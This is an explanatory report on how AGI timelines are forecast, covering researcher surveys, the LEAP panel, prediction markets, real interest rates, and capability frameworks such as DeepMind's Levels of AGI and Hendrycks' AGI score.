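Researchers who were asked for a date expected a 50% chance of automating every task in 20 years, while those who were asked for probabilities reached 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the figures are 17 and 34 years, and the published estimate of 2047 gives both versions of the question equal weight. There is no good evidence about which version produces more accurate forecasts.

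Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for tasks moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it fell 13 years, to 2047, and the median for occupations fell 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. That survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on opinion. By both measures, researchers clearly expected these milestones sooner after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

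Readers mostly see only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", so the shift towards earlier dates seems to have continued. The researchers answered before OpenAI released o3 or GPT-5, and more than a year before the company's pretraining loss began to fall quickly. The results are a useful record of opinion at the end of 2024, but opinion had moved so far in the year before the 2023 survey that they are poor evidence of what the same people would have said at publication.

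### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reduces this delay with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the panel answers a new round of questions, called a wave, on a subject such as robotics or the economy. Participants also write down their reasons.

At its launch in June 2025, the LEAP panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute chose the experts for their standing, whereas AI Impacts invited every author it could reach. LEAP therefore draws on more knowledge of economics and government, but its results depend more on the institute's judgement of who counts as an expert.

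Surveying the same people again also shows whether they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel had first rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. In a survey that draws a new sample each time, a shift this small could easily come from having different respondents.

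Wave 8 also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

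The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the survey's probabilities by the 80% chance that it does arrive this century gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

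LEAP's threshold should be easier to meet than AI Impacts'. It excludes physical work, and an AI can meet it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Yet their median year was 2050, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. The difference must come from who answered, how the institutes asked and how they combined the answers. LEAP's definition is also not fully settled. A footnote to the Wave 8 results describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

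### A forecast of votes presented as a probability

The institute's first LEAP report, in 2025, shows how a summary can change the meaning of an answer. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

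The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An answer of 23% for the rapid scenario could mean that a panelist was certain 23% of the panel would choose it, or that they saw a 23% chance that every panelist would.

Even for a careful forecaster, the probability of a scenario can differ a lot from the share of panelists expected to choose it. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 80% of panelists to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Their expected vote share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%.

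A scenario can also be the closest match without having come true, because panelists must choose one of the three even if none fits the world in 2030 well. After critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out these problems, the institute changed the text. In the corrected version, quoted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

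Researchers ask about future votes because nobody has an objective test for whether progress has been "rapid", and a vote gives a definite result that they can score. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on a vote, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability, though it is about the panel's opinion. That opinion could lag behind the technology if panelists keep raising their standards.

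### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it whenever they like. The platform scores people when a question closes and combines their forecasts into a running estimate, giving more weight to recent ones. In a prediction market, people instead buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance expects to profit from a contract priced at 30 cents, and buying it pushes the price up. The price therefore tends towards an estimate of the event's probability that gives more weight to traders who stake more money.

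Both need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether an event has happened. One long-running Metaculus question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. A single system must:

- pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", in which judges try to tell it from a person
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject in the MMLU exam, and 90% on average
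- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

In 2020 the median forecast date for this question was several decades away. By the start of 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s.

That date is only as good a guide to AGI as those four conditions. The exam looked demanding in 2020, but it is now saturated. The date depends on whichever condition is met last, which may well be the model car or the Turing test. Someone could expect AI to do most office work in 2028 and still forecast 2032 because the robotics will take longer, or because nobody will organise a two-hour test with expert judges sooner. The date could also be too early, since a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to do a person's job. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and no robot, and its forecasts have usually been several years earlier.

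Thin trading can also make market prices unreliable. If few people trade a contract, one person with a few thousand dollars can move the price, and a wrong price can last for weeks because traders would earn too little from correcting it to be worth their time.

The long wait for payment can also distort prices. Suppose a contract on AGI pays out in four years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in four years is then worth about 85 cents today. A trader who puts the chance at 10% will buy "yes" only below 8.5 cents. The same trader will bet on "no" only if "yes" costs more than 23 cents, because the "no" contract also ties up money for four years. Between those prices, the trader does nothing. A market could therefore show 20% even if everyone in it believed 10%. Some exchanges pay interest on money held in contracts, which narrows this range.

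Traders may also value money less in a world with AGI, which would lower the price they will pay for a "yes" contract. If AGI doubles everyone's consumption, an extra dollar might be worth half as much to a trader as it would without AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance would then pay only about 33 cents for a "yes" contract that pays $1 (0.5 × 0.5 divided by (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)). If AGI kills everyone, the payout is worth nothing.

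### What interest rates might reveal

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this last problem to measure expectations. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* argues that long-term interest rates would already be high if investors expected AI to make people much richer or to kill them. Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and professional investors have a strong reason to trade when bonds are mispriced.

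The argument starts with someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save, since extra money will matter less to them then. They also have more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Economists write the relationship as:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, the extra weight people give to the present just because it comes first. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from an extra dollar.

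With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10%, the rate would rise to 11%. This would reduce today's value of an inflation-adjusted $100 due in thirty years from about $41 to about $4. An investor who was sure of explosive growth before others noticed could make a fortune by betting against long-term bonds.

Expecting extinction has a similar effect, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A yearly 5% chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to r. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. The companies that build advanced AI also might not be the ones that gain most from it.

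Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts across countries and periods, and found that real interest rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Long-term real rates were below 2% when they first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

The conclusion is weaker against someone who thinks transformative AI is only quite likely. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for thirty years, or stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 10% for twenty. If investors allow for both possibilities, the formula gives the following thirty-year real rates with the same ρ and θ.

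| Chance that growth jumps to 10% | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of the largest boom in history adds only 0.6 points. Bonds are worth most to people in futures where they are poorer, so the ordinary future affects the price more than its probability alone would suggest. A 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add only about 0.7 points.

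Other factors easily hide changes of that size. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in late 2021 to more than 2% in late 2023, which economists mostly attribute to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. Government deficits, ageing populations and AI investment itself also affect rates. Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates whether or not the investment pays off.

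The formula also treats the whole economy as one typical person. If AI will enrich the owners of capital and push down wages, workers who see this coming should save more, which would lower interest rates. An investor who bets against bonds may also lose money for years before the rest of the market agrees, and if the bet pays off only when a boom begins, the profit arrives when it matters least. The low rates of 2023 are therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they had considered the possibility and dismissed it.

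*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, later tested this argument using US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Under the simplest version of the argument, long-term yields should have risen if each release made transformative AI seem closer. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad.

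Better AI models probably didn't make investors expect less from AI. Investors may have already expected the releases, in which case yields would respond only to how each model compared with the rumours. There were also few major releases, and unrelated economic news arrives every week. The study makes it harder to treat every movement in interest rates as a sign of AI expectations, but it doesn't refute the prediction that rates would rise if investors became convinced.

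### What an average adds and what it hides

Combining forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out. One researcher overestimates how hard robotics is, another underestimates it, and the average is closer to the truth than most individual forecasts. The errors don't cancel when everyone makes the same mistake.

If each of n people makes errors with variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation c, the variance of their average error is s² × (c + (1 − c)/n). When c is 0.3, an average of 2,778 people is about as accurate as an average of three or four people whose errors are independent, so adding more respondents hardly helps. A substantial correlation is plausible because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models. Correlated errors would also fit the results in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, where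 superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

An average also hides how the forecasts are distributed. If half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2080, the median falls somewhere between, perhaps in 2055, a year that hardly anyone on the panel considers likely. A government that planned for 2055 would be unprepared if the first group was right and far too early if the second was. The median could also jump by decades if a few people moved from one group to the other.

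Adamczewski found that when respondents to the 2023 survey gave probabilities for automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many answers were near zero and many near 100%, with fewer in between. Answers about automating all tasks were less polarised but still varied widely. The middle half of his pooled sample put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues found that 44% of those they asked thought their own view of the timing differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed a lot.

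Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Reporting only an average of "about even" would hide this disagreement, since only about a quarter of respondents held that view.

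Forecasters who accept that argument reach dates far from the panel's median. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. LEAP's AGI must also do the work of lawyers, accountants and managers at a limited cost. But anyone who accepts both 2027 for the researcher and 2050 for AGI has to explain why a company with superhuman AI researchers would need more than twenty years to automate the rest of office work.

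Conditional questions can reveal the source of this disagreement. Researchers could ask each panelist when they would expect AGI if AI took over most of the research at a leading laboratory by the end of 2027, and when they would expect it if that had not happened by 2030. If the two camps gave similar dates under the same condition, they would differ mainly about how soon AI can do research, which new evidence could settle within a few years. If their dates were still decades apart, they would disagree about what automated research leads to, and the next benchmark result would do little to resolve that.

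## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and other scales of general ability

Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still give different dates for AGI, because the term has no agreed test. One response is to use a scale instead of a single threshold. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) divided AI systems into six levels, from no AI to superhuman. They first released the paper in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

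### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier attempts to define AGI or something close to it, and found problems with each. The Turing test often shows only how easy people are to fool. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That leaves out abilities with no clear market value, such as emotional intelligence, and seems to require that someone deploy a system before it counts as AGI. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues considered this too narrow, and possibly dangerous, because the AI would pursue only profit.

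From these cases they drew six principles for a usable definition:

- Judge a system by what it can do. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
- Measure both how many tasks it can do and how well it does them.
- Include cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ability.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
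- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if those are hard to score automatically.
- Define stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The fourth principle makes measurement easier by assessing what a system can do, whether or not it has been deployed, since laws and public opinion can delay deployment for years. The fifth calls for tests based on real-world tasks that people value, which makes measurement harder because open-ended work usually needs human judges, who cost more than automatic checks and may disagree.

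### Performance levels

The levels classify AI systems by both performance and generality. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
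| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

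The 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the ratings from September 2023, so the last column does not describe 2026 models.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent translation system therefore has to match the median translator, which is far more than the average person could do.

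A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though the system may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging overall, because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Older definitions of AGI correspond to widely different levels, so people who agree about what a model can do could still disagree about whether it is AGI. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI, which corresponds to level 1. Several well-known definitions, including one from DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, fit level 2 best, and Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. The definition used by the LEAP expert panel resembles level 3 but adds a limit on cost.

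### Which tasks count, and how many a system must pass

Morris and colleagues did not write a test for their levels because they thought the job too complex for one group and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. As a result, nobody has settled which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass. Their definition of a level refers to "most" tasks, but they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%.

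A system's rating can change by two levels depending on what share of abilities must meet a level's threshold. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, and a system reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on eight of them, the 60th on one and the 30th on the last. If 80% of the abilities must meet the threshold, the system is Expert, because eight scores are above the 90th percentile. If 90% must meet it, the system is Competent, because nine scores are above the 50th. If all ten must meet it, the system is Emerging, because one score is below the 50th.

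How testers divide up the tasks matters just as much. If they split the weakest ability into three tests, and the system scores at the 30th percentile on each, only eight of the now twelve scores are above the 90th percentile, and only nine, or 75%, are above the 50th. Under the same 80% rule, the same system drops from Expert to Emerging.

Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. This guards against saturation and contamination, but it could also make a rating impossible to earn, since determined testers can nearly always find something a system does badly. They answer that once a system passes the great majority of tasks, including new ones, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That is reasonable for obscure puzzles, but less so if the system fails at something every office worker does daily.

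"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison group may use AI tools. For driving, it proposes comparing a self-driving car with a person in a modern car that has safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative. Applying the same reasoning to programming would make the comparison group better every year, so an unchanged model could drop from Competent to Emerging. LEAP avoids this by measuring against professionals' performance in 2025.

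### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, according to how people and AI divide the work, because a capable system does not have to act alone.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | General AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | None needed (narrow AI is enough) |
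| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Competent |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or Superhuman |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For instance, a driving examiner may want a learner to drive without any automation. Each level of autonomy also brings its own risks, such as excessive trust in AI used as a consultant, mass job losses at level 4 and misaligned goals at level 5. The levels in AI companies' safety policies grade danger instead.

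Autonomy has arrived earlier than the table's last column suggests, at least in software. By November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about a working week, so a person can give it a long programming job and mostly supervise. That looks like autonomy level 4. The table pairs this level with Expert AGI, a rating DeepMind has not given any model. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that a general system with uneven abilities may allow more autonomy in the fields where it is strongest.

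### A profile of ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to do the measuring that the earlier paper had left to others. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
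- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

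Their procedure has three steps. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks, with several formats for each faculty. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile with margins of error.

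Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas the earlier Levels of AGI compares it only with people who have the relevant skill. Suppose 2% of adults can program. A system that matches the median programmer is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent, but it also outperforms about 99% of the broader sample, most of whom cannot program. The gap is much smaller for an ability such as attention, which everyone uses. Percentiles from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable, and a system at the 99th percentile in a profile may be well short of Exceptional.

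With a profile, testers don't need to choose a pass mark. For the system with eight strong abilities and two weaker ones, they would publish all ten numbers. Readers must still choose a cut-off if they have to decide whether the system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties should do well in many real settings, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

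The paper gives profiles only for three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, DeepMind launched a public competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the competition along with the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Entrants designed tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, whose team won the executive functions prize.

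On 24 November 2026, DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests a different weakness. The exam has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail.

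An average score can hide this kind of unreliability. A model that answers each question correctly 99% of the time has only a 90% chance of getting the same question right ten times in a row, and about a 0.4% chance of answering 544 questions without an error. Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in a profile: random variation between attempts, poorly designed tasks, and tests that fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to measure.

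### A single score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave scores for real models five months before DeepMind's framework came out. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of statistical work on intelligence tests. The paper takes ten domains from the theory and assigns 10 points to each, and a system with all 100 points is AGI.

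| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. If scores kept rising at that rate, a model would reach 100 around the start of 2029, but progress has been uneven across domains. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 29 were in speed and the three kinds of memory, where it had gained only two points on GPT-4. A third of its total gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in these tests. The total could therefore stall for years, or jump if someone found a good way to give models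 lasting memory. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

GPT-5's zero for storing memories means that it could not reliably retain what it had learned from recent experience, such as a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, and they compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Adding up the ten domain scores does not fit the engine comparison well, since a system could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories. Multiplying the scores, a method suited to cases where one missing part makes the whole useless, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead and that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the individual domain scores alongside it.

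The score is also partly a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but don't set fixed questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available. This makes the score harder to game and slower to go out of date, but a different grader's score for a 2026 model would not be strictly comparable with GPT-5's 57%.

### OpenAI's five stages

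OpenAI has used a simpler scale. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five stages: chatbots, reasoners that solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user over several days, innovators that help invent things, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

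These stages are easy to remember and describe things that customers would notice, but they have no comparison group or pass mark. They also assume that abilities arrive in order, whereas a model can be an innovator in one field and an unreliable agent in another. By late 2026, OpenAI's models had produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, which fits the fourth stage, but METR's staff had found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed for them.

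Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had also considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow products can earn enormous sums too, as the iPhone has. A profit threshold is easy to audit, but it measures business success as much as the machine's ability.

### Is generality a matter of degree?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the Levels of AGI a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. A table with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems puts a Go program and a self-driving car together, although driving involves many more kinds of task. Their own scale for generality runs from 0 to 5:

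- 0: no task at all
- 1: one task
- 2: a set of closely related tasks
- 3: several different domains
- 4: most domains of human thought
- 5: all of them

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, AlphaGo gets a 1 and a Waymo self-driving car gets a 2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get a 3, even though Claude could use tools and handle more complicated goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences on three other scales, for autonomy, effect on the world and goal complexity.

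The criticism is fair of the table but less so of the paper's text, which allows for degrees of generality by defining it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The hardest question also remains with a finer scale, because someone still has to list the domains of human thought before anyone can say whether a system has mastered most of them.

### Who writes the test and who marks it

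Everyone who wrote the Levels of AGI worked at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems the levels describe. A developer could gain from a high rating, which attracts investors, or from a low one, which might delay regulation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a commercial interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though not false. He wants anyone adopting a definition to ask who wrote it, who certifies the results and who may revise it.

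DeepMind's researchers have partly addressed this concern. Morris and colleagues left the benchmark open so that others could help write it, and Burnell and colleagues ask for outside auditors. An auditor can catch a developer that scores its own model too generously, but the developer has still chosen which abilities to test. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published its own AI capability indicators in 2025, so governments have an alternative from outside the industry.

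### Human tests for uneven machines

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why an employer can learn something about a candidate from a short exam. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, or "jagged". A model that passes a medical exam may still miscount the objects in a picture, so we may learn little about its other abilities from a test that is informative about people.

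Some tests designed for humans are also poorly suited to machines. The speed tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues include drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 scored zero on that test and only 3 out of 10 for speed overall, although it reads and writes much faster than any person. The circle-drawing score would be irrelevant to someone choosing software to review contracts.

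Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will not matter for AI, and that AI will develop abilities with no human equivalent. They also say that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in one faculty affects real work, and that tests of faculties cannot replace tests of the job itself. Morris and colleagues had already warned against using human intelligence tests on machines without first checking that the tests are valid for machines.

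The two groups disagree, however, about systems that work around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a model that rereads a huge file of notes or searches a database still lacks memory, and that the workaround will fail on jobs that build up weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this can confuse the result, since a system that looks up a historical date has demonstrated search rather than memory. A model with a good note-taking tool could therefore score zero for memory under the first method and well under the second. Testing the whole system seems better for predicting what a product can do, while testing the model alone is more useful for finding out why it fails.

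### Is AGI worth measuring at all?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement, because people's definitions reflect different values. On this view, choosing which abilities count as intelligence is partly a social and political decision, even if researchers present it as a technical one. The paper also argues that a vague goal makes for poor science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it, and that developers can use a promise of generality to put off deciding what a system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

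Morris and colleagues share some of these concerns, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with openly examining the disagreements over what AGI means. Morris and colleagues argue that people already use the concept to set goals, make predictions and discuss risks, so it is better to make it precise than to drop it. Defining several stages also lets policymakers address the risks of each one before any system reaches the last.

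The objection is stronger against AGI as a goal than as something to monitor. A government may need to know how close companies are to building a general replacement for office workers, whether or not it wants them to succeed. But the point about values also applies to measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues' score gives hearing the same weight as mathematics, and no experiment could show whether that weighting is right.

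### Where the models of 2026 fall

If "most tasks" means a simple majority, the best models of late 2026 are probably at least Competent. They match or beat the median professional at much programming, mathematics and writing, and are Expert or better at some of that work. If a system must pass a very high share of tasks, and be able to learn new skills and keep them, the same models may still be Emerging, the level of the first ChatGPT. In that case the rating would be of little use for tracking progress, because it would not have changed even though models have improved greatly since then.

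DeepMind takes the stricter view. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Legg, an author of both DeepMind frameworks, said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. The institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is stricter than Legg's older definition, which required only the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The institute's launch essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks.

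Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological tests, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on a hierarchy of capabilities. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and did all the scoring himself, so the individual verdicts deserve limited weight. The definitions would still give conflicting results for a model with equally uneven abilities today.

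The DeepMind Institute expects the remaining gaps to close soon. If it is right, the choice of pass mark will matter less. If the system in the earlier example raised its two weak abilities to the 95th percentile, it would count as Expert whether the rule required 80%, 90% or all of the tasks.

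## Landmark achievements and tests on real work

People disagree about which tasks a scale of general ability should include and what the pass mark should be. A capability milestone is a single achievement that an AI system either has or hasn't reached. It is harder to judge what reaching it implies about the system's other abilities. People expected chess machines to lead to far more than they did, and many underestimated what would soon follow from olympiad mathematics.

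### What makes a good milestone

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman has proposed four criteria for milestones. A milestone should have clear terms that are easy to check. It should mark something important, such as a crucial ability or an effect on the economy. It should test what people want to know about, not a stand-in for it. And there should be no shortcut to passing it.

Exams usually fail the third criterion. A bar exam works for law graduates because people who pass it usually have other abilities a lawyer needs, such as remembering a client's case from month to month. GPT-4 passed the exam but had no lasting memory and often confidently stated falsehoods.

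Milestones of the form "the first time an AI does X" often fail the fourth. In 1984, a program called Racter "wrote" a published book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. Its 120 pages of strange prose and verse would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written them. Anyone waiting for the first book by a machine would have recorded a success decades before a program could write a coherent chapter.

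Even a well-chosen milestone can become a poor measure of progress as AI improves. Newman suggests, for example, testing whether an AI can resolve a certain percentage of open requests on public software projects to the maintainers' satisfaction. These requests are real work, and testers can make the milestone harder by raising the percentage. But once AI can fix a certain kind of bug, people will use it to fix those bugs, leaving open the requests it can't handle. The success rate could therefore stay flat for years while the models get much better.

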